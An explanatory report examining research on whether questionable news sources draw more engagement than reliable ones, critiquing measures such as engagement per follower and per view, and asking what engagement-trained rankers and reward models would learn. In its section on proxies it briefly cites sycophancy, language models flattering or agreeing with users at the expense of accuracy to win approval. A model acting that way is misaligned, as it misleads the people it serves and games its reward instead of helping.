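# The engagement gap between questionable and reliable news sources, and what it means for training AI on engagement

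## News reliability ratings, engagement counts and training signals

Social media platforms record who likes, shares and comments on each post. The companies use these records to train the software that picks the next posts, and chatbot developers can train on similar signals from their own users. The records include reactions to news, which varies widely in quality. Several research groups have compared outlets that repeatedly publish false or misleading stories with outlets that meet ordinary journalistic standards, and have reported that the less reliable outlets draw more reactions than their follower counts would suggest. If people do react more to questionable news, what does a system trained on those reactions learn?

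An AI trained on engagement learns to get reactions. It is harder to say whether that also means more questionable news, in large part because of what the studies counted and how they sorted the outlets.

### Reactions, views and followers

Engagement means the recorded reactions to a post, such as likes, shares, comments and replies. Views are the number of times the platform displayed the post, and they need a separate count because most people who see a post leave no recorded reaction. Followers are the accounts that have signed up for a source's posts. Their number gives only a rough idea of the source's audience. On X, for example, about half of the roughly 1,500 candidate posts for a user's feed come from accounts the user does not follow (Li and Gao, 2026, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*).

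Large accounts get more reactions because of their size, so researchers usually divide engagement by followers or views. Engagement per follower is an account's average number of interactions per post divided by its number of followers. Engagement per view is the number of interactions divided by the number of times the content was displayed. SIMODS, a European project led by the non-profit Science Feedback, uses engagement per follower. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) defines the "misinformation premium" as the engagement per follower of questionable accounts divided by that of reliable ones. A premium of 1 would mean that both groups get the same engagement per follower.

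The choice of divisor can reverse the answer. Take two invented outlets, each with one post:

| | Questionable outlet | Reliable outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Views | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| Reactions | 400 | 6,000 |
| Reactions per 1,000 followers | 40 | 6 |
| Reactions per 100 views | 2 | 3 |

The questionable outlet gets almost seven times as much engagement per follower but trails on the other two measures. These results are consistent because its post reached well beyond its own followers, and the people who saw it were slightly less likely to react.

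Researchers often use follower counts because platforms publish them and withhold other figures. Science Feedback could get view counts only for YouTube in *An unfair (algorithmic?) advantage*, its analysis of 195 news accounts before the 2024 European elections. For Facebook and Instagram, it added up comments, reshares, likes and other reactions, counting each equally. Its YouTube figures are therefore views per follower and don't include reactions.

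### Who decides that a source is questionable

Here, a questionable source is an outlet or account that, according to raters, repeatedly publishes false or misleading material, and a reliable source is one that meets basic standards of accuracy. Studies also call these sources "low-credibility" and "high-credibility". Almost all the researchers take these judgements from a few rating organisations instead of making their own.

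NewsGuard employs journalists to rate the reliability of news outlets and covers more than 35,000 of them, according to its *News Reliability Ratings*. Under its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, an analyst passes or fails each site on nine criteria worth a total of 100 points. A site earns 22 points for not publishing false or egregiously misleading content at a significant level and 18 for gathering information responsibly. The remaining points are for practices such as correcting errors, separating news from opinion, writing honest headlines and naming the owner. NewsGuard considers a site that scores below 60 unreliable.

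A site that fails only the two most heavily weighted criteria scores exactly 60, just enough to be rated credible. Another site could publish nothing false and still score 55 if it issued no corrections, mixed opinion into its news, hid its owner, left its advertising unlabelled and named no authors. Such cases are probably rare, since these habits tend to go together, but the score measures journalistic practice as a whole, including truthfulness.

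Under the *Methodology* of Media Bias/Fact Check, an independent website, reviewers read at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories. They compute a factual score from failed fact checks (40%), sourcing (25%), transparency (25%) and one-sidedness (10%). A second rating, for credibility, adds points for political moderation, web traffic and ten years of existence. An outlet with a "mixed" factual record and a clear left or right lean gets 2 points and a low credibility rating if few people visit it, but 4 points and a medium rating if it has heavy traffic. If a study sorts outlets by this rating and then divides their engagement by followers, audience size has already had some influence on the labels.

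Hearing Voices' *Iffy Index of Unreliable Sources* is a blocklist of sites that Media Bias/Fact Check both rates low for credibility and classes as questionable or as conspiracy and pseudoscience. Some studies use an extended version called Iffy+. The index's founder, Barrett Golding, told the Reynolds Journalism Institute that political bias plays no part in which sites are listed. That is true of the direction of a site's bias, but its extremity can matter, because extreme bias is one of the grounds on which Media Bias/Fact Check classes a source as questionable.

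*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings. The correlations between pairs ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, so the raters put outlets in broadly similar order. However, the same threshold can divide the sets very differently. With a threshold of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, 80% of the outlets rated by professional fact-checkers fell below the line, compared with 29% of those rated by the company Ad Fontes Media. Much of that difference comes from which outlets each rater chose to rate. Blocklists have a further weakness. When Lin and colleagues count every unlisted site as reliable, the site whatdoesitmean gets the highest possible score, though the fact-checkers had given it zero.

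Lin and colleagues then merged the sets into one score for each of 11,520 web domains. A statistical model filled in the many missing ratings (the fact-checkers had covered only 60 domains), and a principal component analysis found the single number that best summarised the ratings. That number accounts for 68% of the variation. Science Feedback's *Consensus Credibility Scores* similarly merges lists that range from 13 to 11,519 domains. It also involves some human judgement. For example, the French weekly Courrier International describes its sources in prose, and an analyst at Science Feedback turned the descriptions into numbers. For the election study, Science Feedback kept only outlets that scored above 0.7 or below 0.3, which avoids disputes over borderline cases but leaves out the middle of the news market.

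### A rated source and a single article

All these scores are given to outlets rather than to individual articles. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this assumes each outlet's articles are uniform in quality, which is rarely if ever true, and that poor outlets often reprint stories from good ones such as the Associated Press. *The Game Theory of Fake News* (2021) used 1,000 articles from 20 misinformation sites and 20 mainstream ones. Readers rated the misinformation sites' headlines as less accurate on average, but they rated many of them above many mainstream headlines. These ratings are readers' impressions, not fact checks, so the actual overlap in accuracy between the two groups may be smaller or larger.

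Researchers accept the shortcut because checking individual posts is slow. For its 2026 measurement, Science Feedback collected about 3.3 million posts, and its fact-checkers judged a sample of 500 per platform and country, about 12,000 in total. It sampled posts in proportion to their views, so a video with a million views was 100 times more likely to be picked than one with ten thousand. Li and Gao add that the shortcut is practical because when software has to select who sees a new post, nobody has checked the post's claims yet, but its source's record is already available.

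People can also mislead with true articles from good newspapers, which is a more awkward problem. Goel, Green and colleagues (2025), in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, studied news links that a panel of American Twitter users posted between May 2018 and November 2021. They labelled an outlet as fake news if NewsGuard had found that it regularly published false content, a stricter test than a low total score. For each pair of articles, one from a fake news outlet and one from a reliable outlet, they counted the users who had shared both and corrected for each article's popularity. They then compared the top 1% of mainstream articles on this measure, the "co-shared" group, with a control group of articles from the same outlets outside the top 5%.

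Software then extracted simple narratives of who does what to whom ("vaccine kill people") from all the texts and matched them against narratives that recur in fake news or appear in claims that fact-checkers had found false. Co-shared articles contained 0.94 matching narratives on average, and control articles contained 0.58. Goel and colleagues treat the 0.58 as background noise, since any two news texts share some phrasing. Part of the difference reflects the politics of the people sharing, but co-shared articles still had about 1.24 times the odds of containing a potentially misleading narrative after an adjustment for this.

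One of their cases is a 2012 New York Times report headlined "As More Vote by Mail, Faulty Ballots Could Impact Elections". In 2020, people who shared stories about voter fraud recirculated it, and some of them emphasized that it came from the Times. The article is more careful than its headline and is about a different election.

Three annotators read 100 of these users' tweets sharing mainstream articles, and a majority saw criticism in only 3, which suggests that the users were rarely sharing the articles to attack them. Two other doubts are harder to dismiss. The software reads one sentence at a time, so it misses when the next sentence refutes a claim, and Goel and colleagues did not separate a shared narrative from a shared interest in a topic. Even so, the vote-by-mail example shows that a "reliable" label on a post does not determine what its readers will take from it, and a feed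 that favoured reliable outlets would have favoured that article too.

### How a system learns from reactions

When someone likes a post without sharing it, the platform records that this user liked this post but didn't share it. Engineers use a very large number of these records to train a ranker, the model that predicts how users will react to each candidate post and orders the feed accordingly. Given a description of the user and the post, the ranker outputs a probability *p* for each kind of reaction. Training penalizes each prediction according to what the user did, usually by −log *p* if the user reacted that way and −log(1 − *p*) if not, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total penalty.

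To fill a feed, the ranker makes these predictions for every candidate, a formula combines them into one score (X uses a weighted sum), and the candidates with the highest scores go to the top. People's reactions to what they see are added to the log, and the engineers train the ranker again. Li and Gao distinguish predicting reactions, which is forecasting, from deciding how much each reaction should count, which is a judgement by the platform. Neither step takes accuracy into account unless someone adds it. Science Feedback found that at least 35 of the 39 signals Facebook disclosed for one of its feed systems are based on engagement or views.

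A ranker learns what a person does after the platform has shown them a post, so the closest measure in studies of questionable news is engagement per view. A large gap in engagement per follower may matter for other reasons, but it doesn't on its own show what a ranker would learn from the log.

Developers first train language models, the systems behind chatbots, to predict the next word in a huge body of text. To make the answers more useful, they then have the model write several answers to the same request, and people mark which one they prefer. Developers often use these choices to train a second model that gives each answer a number *r*, called the reward. They fit this model so that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Over many rounds, they train the language model to make high-reward answers more likely, usually with a penalty that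 stops it from drifting too far from where it began.

A developer could take the number in this procedure from thumbs-up clicks, conversation length, or likes on posts the model has written, instead of from careful comparisons. In the following sections, an engagement signal is engagement data used as a ranker's target or as a reward. The two kinds of system differ in one way that seems important. A language model can write new posts to suit the reward, while a recommender can only choose among existing ones.

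### When the measure stands in for the goal

Platforms and developers presumably want people to find the service worthwhile. They can count likes, so they use likes as a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its makers want.

Engagement is a loose proxy even before anyone optimises for it. Facebook users shared 75% of news links without opening them, according to NJIT's *What are the odds Facebook users read the news articles*, which reports on a study of more than 35 million public posts from 2017 to 2020. Sharing is also a poor sign of belief. *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online* (Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) found that a headline's truth strongly affected how accurate people judged it but had little effect on whether they intended to share it.

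Optimising for reactions makes them a less reliable guide to usefulness. Suppose that the reactions to a post are the sum of its usefulness and its power to provoke, and that the two vary independently. In an ordinary sample, posts with more reactions will be more useful on average, so reactions look like a sound proxy. The post with the most reactions out of 1,500 is probably well above average on both, but if posts differ more in provocation than in usefulness, most of its lead will come from provocation. The stricter the selection, the more provocative the selected posts will tend to be. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law: a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people use it as a target. A familiar example in language models is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, which can earn approval without helping.

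### Where a gap could come from

How much of this applies to news depends on why questionable sources would draw more reactions. Science Feedback acknowledges that questionable accounts could have followers who spend more time online and react more to everything, and that the reliable accounts in its sample tend to belong to big media organisations that have very large followings and post constantly. Researchers can test for differences between posters by comparing posts by the same person (user fixed effects), which removes the effect of the poster's lasting traits. If the followers explain the gap, a ranker with data on each user can attribute the extra reactions to the user rather than the post. A reward that pools everyone's clicks doesn't separate the two, so a language model trained on it would lean towards the tastes of the people who click most.

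The engagement gap may instead come from the content of the posts. Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, in *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), pointed to the novelty of false stories on Twitter, and others have pointed to emotion. If content is the cause, a ranker that favours such posts is predicting engagement correctly, and it will favour the same qualities in any source, including a reputable newspaper.

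The remaining possible explanation is the recommendation algorithm. People can only react to what they see, and a YouTube executive estimated in 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of views on the site. If a feed shows a post to more people, the post gets more reactions per follower even if nobody likes it any better. Li and Gao therefore criticise studies of observed engagement, because researchers cannot tell from them whether a difference comes from human attention or from the recommender. Science Feedback favours a combined hypothesis, that questionable content is somewhat more engaging and that feeds built around engagement then multiply the advantage. A ranker trained on the resulting engagement data would learn partly from readers' preferences and partly from the previous ranker's output.

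## How large the engagement gap is under different measures

Questionable sources get between a tenth and eleven times the engagement of reliable ones, depending on the platform and the measure. Their lead is largest when researchers divide engagement by followers, and smaller when they divide it by views. Reliable American news outlets have had much more total engagement than questionable ones on both Facebook and X.

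### Engagement per follower in four European countries

The highest ratios come from Science Feedback's second SIMODS measurement, which covers Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. The researchers took accounts from two lists. For the first, they searched each platform for posts from October 2025 on the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics, and ranked the accounts by the total views of those posts. Fact-checkers reviewed the top 200 accounts for each platform and language, removed those devoted to entertainment, sport or celebrities, and kept the 50 with the most views. The second list predates the first SIMODS measurement in spring 2025. It contains accounts that the fact-checkers already knew from their work as frequent sources of misinformation or as trustworthy, and some they found through merged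 credibility ratings.

On the first list, an account counted as questionable if it had shared at least two posts with false or misleading information, and as reliable if at least 95% of its posts were trustworthy and informative. Accounts that met neither condition, many of which mostly post opinions, formed a third group. The researchers left out politicians and parties. They merged the two lists, added up the likes, comments and shares on each post they could retrieve, and calculated the average number of interactions per post per 1,000 followers:

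| Platform | Reliable | Questionable | Neither | Published premium | Questionable ÷ reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 0.7 | 8 | 3.0 | 11 | 11.4 |
| X | 1.26 | 11.9 | 18.1 | 10 | 9.4 |
| Facebook | 0.62 | 4.8 | 1.4 | 9 | 7.7 |
| Instagram | 4.3 | 13.3 | 16.8 | 4 | 3.1 |
| TikTok | 12.7 | 27 | 38.2 | 2 | 2.1 |
| LinkedIn | 1.6 | 2.2 | 9.6 | 1 | 1.4 |

The published premiums for Facebook and Instagram are higher than the rates imply, and rounding can't account for the difference. Even dividing the top of the 95% confidence interval for questionable accounts by the bottom of the interval for reliable ones gives only 8.4 on Facebook and 3.5 on Instagram. Science Feedback doesn't explain the difference. The published figures may be left over from an earlier draft, since the same document gives YouTube's premium as 11 in its main text and 8 in an appendix, and 8 is also the value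 in Science Feedback's *Measuring the State of Online Disinformation in Europe*, which reports the first measurement. The recalculated ratios seem safer to use, and they don't change the order of the platforms.

In the first measurement, from March and April 2025, the premium was about 8 on YouTube, 7 on Facebook, 5 on Instagram and X, and 2 on TikTok, and there was none on LinkedIn. The second publication gives the earlier value for X as about 4 instead of 5. It reports that the premium rose to about 10 on X and about 11 on YouTube, and describes these as the most important significant changes.

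Much of the rise on X may come from a change in which accounts were sampled, rather than from X favouring questionable accounts more strongly. The researchers drew up a new list of most-viewed accounts for the second measurement, and for X they had to use those accounts' posts from January 2026 because the site's interface doesn't go back far enough. When they followed the same accounts from one period to the next, they found no significant difference between questionable and reliable accounts in how engagement per follower had changed.

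### Accounts of similar size

Reliable accounts in the SIMODS sample have far more followers than questionable ones, averaging 1,029,000 on X compared with 115,000. Small accounts tend to get more reactions per follower whatever they post. For example, if reactions grew with the square root of the number of followers, an account with a ninth of the followers would get three times as many reactions per follower for the same content.

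To check for this, Science Feedback split the questionable accounts on each platform into four equal groups by follower count, and compared each group with the reliable accounts in the same range. LinkedIn had enough variation for only two groups. Dividing the questionable rate by the reliable rate in each range gives these premiums:

| Platform | Fewest followers | Second group | Third group | Most followers |
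|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 5.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| X | 2.8 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 28.5 |
| Facebook | 8.1 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| Instagram | 4.6 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| TikTok | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| LinkedIn | 0.5 | 0.4 | – | – |

Science Feedback concludes that the results are generally unchanged when accounts are compared within follower ranges. Questionable accounts do still lead in every range on YouTube, X, Facebook and Instagram, but the size of the lead often changes. YouTube's overall premium of 11 is higher than the premium in any of its four ranges, so part of it must come from questionable channels being smaller. On TikTok, there is no premium among accounts with fewer than 360,000 followers.

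On LinkedIn, the direction also changes when accounts are grouped by size. Questionable accounts are slightly ahead overall, but reliable accounts get between two and three times as much engagement per follower in both size groups. The overall figure is misleading because the questionable accounts are much smaller, with 5,000 followers on average against 249,000 for the reliable ones. Science Feedback describes the LinkedIn difference as not significant, although its published confidence intervals for the two kinds of account don't overlap in either size group.

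X is the exception in the other direction. Its premium is highest among large accounts, mainly because large reliable accounts get only 0.2 interactions per post per 1,000 followers. The gap on X therefore isn't explained by questionable accounts being small. However, accounts are only loosely matched by size. The top TikTok group runs from 360,000 to 2.6 million followers, so two accounts in it can still differ sevenfold.

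### Choosing and labelling the accounts

Selecting accounts by views distorts comparisons of engagement because smaller accounts need more views per follower to qualify. Suppose an account needs two million views to make the list. An account with a million followers needs two views per follower, while an account with 100,000 followers needs twenty. Small accounts on the list will therefore be unusually successful ones, and in this sample the questionable accounts are mostly the smaller ones. Comparing accounts of similar size removes much of this distortion, since they need a similar number of views per follower to qualify.

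Science Feedback's other reply is that questionable accounts also have more engagement per follower than reliable ones on the fact-checkers' list, which wasn't ranked by views. Selection by views therefore can't be the whole explanation. (The two lists can't be compared for LinkedIn, because its most-viewed list contained no questionable accounts.) But the fact-checkers' list may have a similar bias. Edelson, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding Engagement with U.S. (Mis)Information News Sources on Facebook* that fact-checkers tend to concentrate on posts with high engagement. The questionable accounts they know best are therefore probably ones with high engagement.

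The labelling rule also makes it easy to call an account questionable. An account that misleads in one post out of a hundred has about a 2% chance of sharing at least two misleading posts among 20, and about a 60% chance among 200. The label therefore depends partly on how much an account posts, and a busy account with two errors in 200 posts would meet the definitions of both "questionable" and "reliable". The fact-checkers' list again offers some reassurance, because it is meant to contain frequent offenders. Even so, the engagement figures average over all of an account's posts, true and false, so they don't show that people reacted more to the false ones.

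On X, Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn, accounts that are neither reliable nor questionable get more engagement per follower than either of those groups. Compared with these accounts, questionable accounts have a premium only on Facebook (about 3.4) and YouTube (about 2.7). Much of their premium over reliable accounts on the other platforms therefore seems to come from how little people react to professional news accounts, rather than from any special appeal of misinformation. Someone who posts opinions under their own name may get more replies than a newspaper that posts links to its articles. Neither of Science Feedback's two checks addresses this, because both compare questionable accounts only with reliable ones.

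### Dividing by views

Engagement per follower combines how many people a post reaches with how often those people react. For any single post,

engagement ÷ followers = (views ÷ followers) × (engagement ÷ views).

Science Feedback has view counts for these accounts on three platforms. Questionable accounts get about five times as many views per post per follower as reliable accounts on YouTube and X, and about twice as many on TikTok. Dividing the premiums by these ratios shows roughly what is left for engagement per view:

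- On X, the premium of about 10 is about five times the views per follower and twice the engagement per view.
- On YouTube, the premium of 11 leaves a factor of about 2.2. The appendix's figure of 8 would leave 1.6.
- On TikTok, the premium is about 2 for both interactions and views, which leaves no difference in engagement per view.

These are estimates from rounded figures. Dividing average engagement per follower by average views per follower also gives a weighted average of engagement per view, in which posts with more views per follower count for more. Still, most of the premium on all three platforms seems to come from reach. A ranker learns from engagement per view, so the gap it would learn on X is closer to a factor of two than to a factor of ten.

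In *Understanding Engagement Dynamics with (Un)Reliable News Publishers on Twitter*, Mohammadinodooshan and Carlsson calculated engagement per view directly. They collected 75 million posts by 2,041 American news publishers between June 2018 and January 2023. They used Media Bias/Fact Check labels to sort the publishers into five political groups, and the Iffy index to classify them as reliable or unreliable. View counts were available only for the last 48 days, which left 1.9 million posts with a total of 22 billion views. These posts received about one reaction for every 160 views.

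Unreliable publishers had higher engagement per view in all five political groups. The difference was statistically significant in every group except the Left (p = 0.08). The Left-Center, Least Biased and Right-Center groups contain only 9 or 10 unreliable publishers each. Mohammadinodooshan and Carlsson suggest the gap exists because unreliable publishers post more provocative material and have more tightly knit audiences, but didn't test either explanation.

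Per follower, unreliable publishers were clearly ahead only in the Left and Right groups. The gap is more consistent per view, even though the SIMODS figures suggest that views account for most of it. This is probably because Mohammadinodooshan and Carlsson added up each post's engagement per follower over the whole period instead of taking an average, so publishers could raise their score by posting more. Unreliable publishers tended to post less in every group but the Left. In the Right group, the typical unreliable publisher has more engagement per follower than the typical reliable one, but when all publishers are combined, the reliable ones have about 19 interactions per follower and the unreliable ones 13. These combined figures mostly reflect the largest publishers.

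Engagement per view is still an imperfect measure of a post's appeal, because it also depends on who sees the post. If X shows an outlet's posts mainly to the outlet's most devoted readers, they will get more reactions per view. The effect of such differences in audience could be large, since Mosleh and colleagues found only about 7% more engagement for lower-quality news when they compared posts by the same person.

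### Total engagement

Multiplying a group's average number of followers by its average interaction rate, both from the SIMODS tables, gives a rough estimate of interactions per post. On X, reliable accounts average 1,029,000 followers and 1.26 interactions per thousand followers, or about 1,300 interactions per post. Questionable accounts average 115,000 followers and 11.9 interactions per thousand, or about 1,370 per post. The rate for questionable accounts is therefore nearly ten times as high, even though the estimated number of interactions per post is almost the same.

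On TikTok, the same calculation gives about 11,300 interactions per post for reliable accounts and 3,200 for questionable ones, even though questionable accounts have twice the engagement per follower. Reliable accounts also get more interactions per post on Instagram and LinkedIn. Questionable accounts get more on YouTube (about 3,500 versus 1,100) and Facebook (about 1,000 versus 570).

Multiplying two averages gives only a rough estimate, which can be badly wrong. For example, if one account has 1,000 followers and 50 interactions per thousand, and another has 199,000 followers and 1 interaction per thousand, their posts get 50 and 199 interactions, an average of about 125. But the average following is 100,000 and the average rate is 25.5 per thousand, so their product is 2,550. This is far too high because the smaller account has the higher rate, which is also the usual pattern in the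 SIMODS data. The true numbers are therefore probably lower than the estimates for both groups, and not necessarily by the same proportion. The groups could well differ on X despite the near-tie, though a tenfold difference in reactions per post seems unlikely.

Researchers have actual totals for two older collections of American news. Edelson and colleagues studied 7.5 million posts from the Facebook pages of 2,551 news publishers, made between August 2020 and January 2021. They classed a publisher as a source of misinformation if either NewsGuard or Media Bias/Fact Check had described it with the terms "conspiracy", "fake news" or "misinformation". That applied to 236 publishers. Three ways of comparing the groups gave three different answers:

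- In total, posts from questionable publishers received 2 billion interactions, and posts from the others received 5.4 billion.
- Per post, questionable publishers had about six times as much engagement.
- Per follower, the median questionable publisher had 1.46 interactions over the whole period, against 2.06 for the median of the other publishers. The means were the other way round, at 3.71 and 3.15, probably because a few questionable publishers did extremely well.

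The sixfold lead per post partly reflects audience size. In every political group except the Far Right, questionable pages typically had more followers than the others. On the Far Left, for instance, the median was 1.1 million followers for questionable pages and 248,000 for the rest. In the SIMODS sample, by contrast, reliable accounts are larger on every platform, so the comparison depends heavily on which accounts researchers include. The Far Right was the only group in which questionable publishers had more total engagement than other publishers (1.23 billion interactions to 575 million), but the median post from a questionable publisher got more engagement in all five groups.

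The pattern is similar among the X publishers. In Mohammadinodooshan and Carlsson's figures, summed across political groups, the 169 unreliable publishers made 5% of the posts and had 13% of the followers, but received 27% of the interactions. They received more than seven times as many interactions per post as reliable publishers, although reliable publishers received far more in total. That ratio depends heavily on the politically neutral outlets, which made almost half of the reliable publishers' posts and got only about 14 interactions per post.

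Edelson and colleagues acknowledge that when a page's engagement is divided by its number of followers, a single viral post can determine the page's whole score, and modest engagement can look large if the page has very few followers. They did not divide individual posts' engagement by followers, because Facebook may show a viral post to many people who don't follow the page.

*Followers do not dictate the virality of news outlets on social media* (Sangiorgio, Cinelli and colleagues, 2024) also supports their caution. It analysed about 57 million Facebook posts by more than a thousand news outlets. From one day or week to the next, the growth of an outlet's engagement didn't depend on how many followers it had. A small page was about as likely as a large one to double its engagement in a week. Over three months, smaller pages' engagement grew faster. These results concern changes in engagement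 rather than its level. Large accounts do get more reactions overall, and among the X publishers the rank correlation between followers and interactions was 0.84. Follower counts are therefore informative, but they are a poor estimate of how many people had the chance to react to a particular post. Sangiorgio and colleagues also found that engagement with unreliable outlets declined over the long term, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that unreliability gives an outlet a lasting advantage.

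### Counting articles and links

All these comparisons use the publishers' own accounts, but people see much of the news on social media through links posted by other users. In *Understanding Differences in News Article Interaction Patterns on Facebook*, Mohammadinodooshan and Carlsson (2023) counted interactions with individual articles, whoever had shared them. They used 19,050 articles that analysts at the ratings company Ad Fontes Media had scored one by one for reliability, so a good article from a poor outlet could get a high score. A browser tool from Facebook gave them the interactions with every post linking to an article, including posts visible only to friends. Only 31% of these interactions were with the public posts that Facebook's research database tracked.

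The most reliable articles averaged the most interactions, about 18,000 each. The least reliable averaged about 12,900, and the next group up about 12,300. Fairly reliable articles, the second most reliable group, averaged the fewest, about 9,600. The medians were in the same order, from 1,218 for the most reliable articles to 891 for the fairly reliable ones. The differences between the most reliable articles and the two unreliable groups weren't statistically significant, so the firmest result is that the fairly reliable articles trailed the rest.

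There is little evidence that people share misinformation more privately than reliable news on Facebook, which matters because most studies cover only public posts. Public posts accounted for 28% of interactions with the most reliable articles, 34% with fairly reliable ones and 29% with the least reliable. Counting only public posts therefore understates engagement at both ends of the scale by about the same proportion. These averages describe only articles that had already found some audience. Facebook deliberately blurs the combined counts for privacy, and they aren't dependable below 100 interactions, so Mohammadinodooshan and Carlsson dropped all articles below that level, more than a third of their original collection.

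A count per article also says nothing about how many times people posted it. Di Martino, Galeazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Platform Sorting Drives Ideological Fragmentation in the Social Media Ecosystem*, took account of this by comparing engagement with the supply of links. They collected posts about the 2020 and 2024 American presidential elections and used Media Bias/Fact Check's labels to identify links to questionable sources. If people reacted equally to all links, questionable sources' share of engagement would match their share of links. In 2024 it often didn't:

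| Platform | Questionable share of links | Questionable share of engagement | Engagement per link, questionable ÷ reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 16.7% | 35.3% | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 25.3% | 40.3% | 2.0 |
| Truth Social | 79.8% | 85.2% | 1.5 |
| X | 30.4% | 25.3% | 0.8 |
| Bluesky | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.3 |
| Reddit | 3.6% | 0.4% | 0.1 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. A group's share of engagement divided by its share of links is its engagement per link relative to the platform's average. The column divides this figure for questionable sources by the figure for reliable ones. On the platforms with 2020 data, the ratio that year was on the same side of 1 as in the table: about 1.3 on Facebook, 3.3 on YouTube, 0.8 on X (then Twitter) and 0.1 on Reddit. The rise on Facebook since 2020 is hard to interpret because Facebook had closed the research tool that supplied the 2020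 data, and the replacement returned far fewer links.

The result for X and the SIMODS premium of about ten measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Di Martino and colleagues counted links from all accounts, including those with hardly any followers, and didn't divide engagement by followers or views. If accounts with small audiences post a large share of the links to questionable sources, those links will get few reactions each, even if questionable outlets' own accounts get a lot of engagement for their size. The two figures also cover different countries and dates.

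The audience probably explains much of the pattern on Reddit and Bluesky. Users of both mostly share left-leaning news, and in the Reddit data, which come from a single political forum, left-leaning sources got significantly more engagement than their share of links would predict. To separate reliability from politics, Di Martino and colleagues randomly shuffled the "questionable" and "reliable" labels among sources with the same political leaning on the same platform. They did this 1,000 times and checked whether the real difference in engagement was larger than the shuffled ones. By this test, reliable sources accounted for the extra engagement with left-leaning news on Reddit. Left-leaning news also got more engagement than its share of links on YouTube in 2024, but questionable sources accounted for it. A model trained on Reddit reactions could therefore learn nearly the opposite lesson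 about left-leaning sources from a model trained on YouTube reactions.

The shuffling is necessary because a handful of outlets can dominate the totals. Links to Fox News, which Media Bias/Fact Check labels questionable, accounted for about half of all the YouTube engagement in the 2020 data and almost a third in 2024. In both years, they made up nearly four-fifths of the engagement with questionable sources, so YouTube's high ratios depend largely on how raters classify Fox News.

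## Whether the gap is widest on sensitive topics

The evidence doesn't show that the gap is generally widest on sensitive topics. In the most direct test, the gap more than doubled on Facebook for posts about the European Union and its elections, but narrowed on Instagram. People on social media turned towards reliable outlets, at least for a while, when Covid arrived and again when Russia invaded Ukraine.

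The question is hard to answer partly because "sensitive" can mean several things. A topic may be sensitive mainly because people disagree bitterly about it (migration), because it frightens them (a new virus), because mistakes about it can do serious harm (cancer treatment), or because people often lie about it (voter fraud). These differences could matter, since a frightened reader may want a source they can trust, while someone in the middle of an argument may want claims that support their side.

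To show that the gap is wider on a sensitive topic, a study has to compare questionable accounts' engagement with reliable accounts' both on that topic and on other topics. It has to use the same accounts and the same measure for both ratios. A high ratio on vaccine news alone isn't enough, because questionable accounts also tend to get more engagement per follower on news in general. If they get three times as much as reliable accounts on vaccines and three times as much on everything else, the gap is no wider on vaccines.

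### EU and election posts in 2024

Science Feedback came close to this in its analysis of 195 news accounts from six EU countries before the 2024 European elections. It collected everything the accounts posted between 1 January and 14 June. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then scored each post from 0 to 10 on whether it was about the EU, its politicians and policies, or the elections. Posts that scored above 5 counted as EU posts. A person inspected 50 posts and found that 49 were clearly on the topic and one was ambiguous.

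The table gives the average number of interactions (Facebook and Instagram) or views (YouTube) per post per 1,000 followers, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Platform and posts | Number of posts (questionable / reliable) | Questionable | Reliable | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, all | 71,871 / 160,607 | 1.03 (0.99–1.07) | 0.32 (0.31–0.33) | 3.22 |
| Facebook, EU | 2,062 / 4,617 | 1.95 (1.77–2.12) | 0.26 (0.24–0.27) | 7.50 |
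| Instagram, all | 11,369 / 40,009 | 18.77 (17.91–19.63) | 8.35 (8.12–8.60) | 2.25 |
| Instagram, EU | 542 / 1,148 | 13.55 (12.09–15.03) | 8.00 (7.31–8.75) | 1.69 |
| YouTube, all | 6,676 / 12,011 | 200.71 (172.54–238.12) | 141.05 (119.58–165.69) | 1.42 |
| YouTube, EU | 331 / 1,256 | 262.33 (192.02–344.20) | 114.00 (60.70–180.21) | 2.30 |

On Facebook, questionable accounts got almost twice their usual engagement when they posted about the EU, while reliable accounts got about a fifth less than usual. On Instagram, questionable accounts got over a quarter less engagement than usual on EU posts, while engagement with reliable accounts barely changed. Judging by the published intervals, both changes in the ratio of questionable to reliable engagement are larger than chance would likely produce.

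The rise on YouTube is much less certain. A rough calculation from the intervals, treating them as independent, puts the ratio for EU videos between about 0.84 and about 3 times the ratio for all videos. Only 331 of the EU videos came from questionable channels.

Even the Facebook result is less certain than its narrow intervals suggest. Science Feedback seems to have calculated them by resampling thousands of posts, but those posts come from only 34 questionable accounts and 33 reliable ones. (Instagram had 21 and 45, and YouTube 25 and 37.) A different choice of accounts could have moved the ratios outside the intervals.

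The averages also give more weight to accounts that post more, and the accounts that post most about the EU may not be the ones that post most overall. Suppose one questionable account always gets 3 interactions per 1,000 followers and the rest always get 0.5. If that account makes a fifth of the group's posts but half of its EU posts, the group averages 1.0 on all posts and 1.75 on EU posts. That is close to the Facebook pattern, yet no account gets more engagement on its EU posts than on its other posts. Comparing each account's EU posts with its own other posts would avoid this problem, but Science Feedback compared only the group averages.

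The baseline of "all posts" may also cover different topics for the two kinds of account. A national newspaper's posts include football and recipes, while a conspiracy site's may well be mostly about vaccines, migrants and the war. The Facebook ratio of 3.22 may therefore already include much more sensitive material from questionable sources than from reliable ones. A cleaner test would compare EU posts with posts on an uncontroversial subject that both kinds of account cover.

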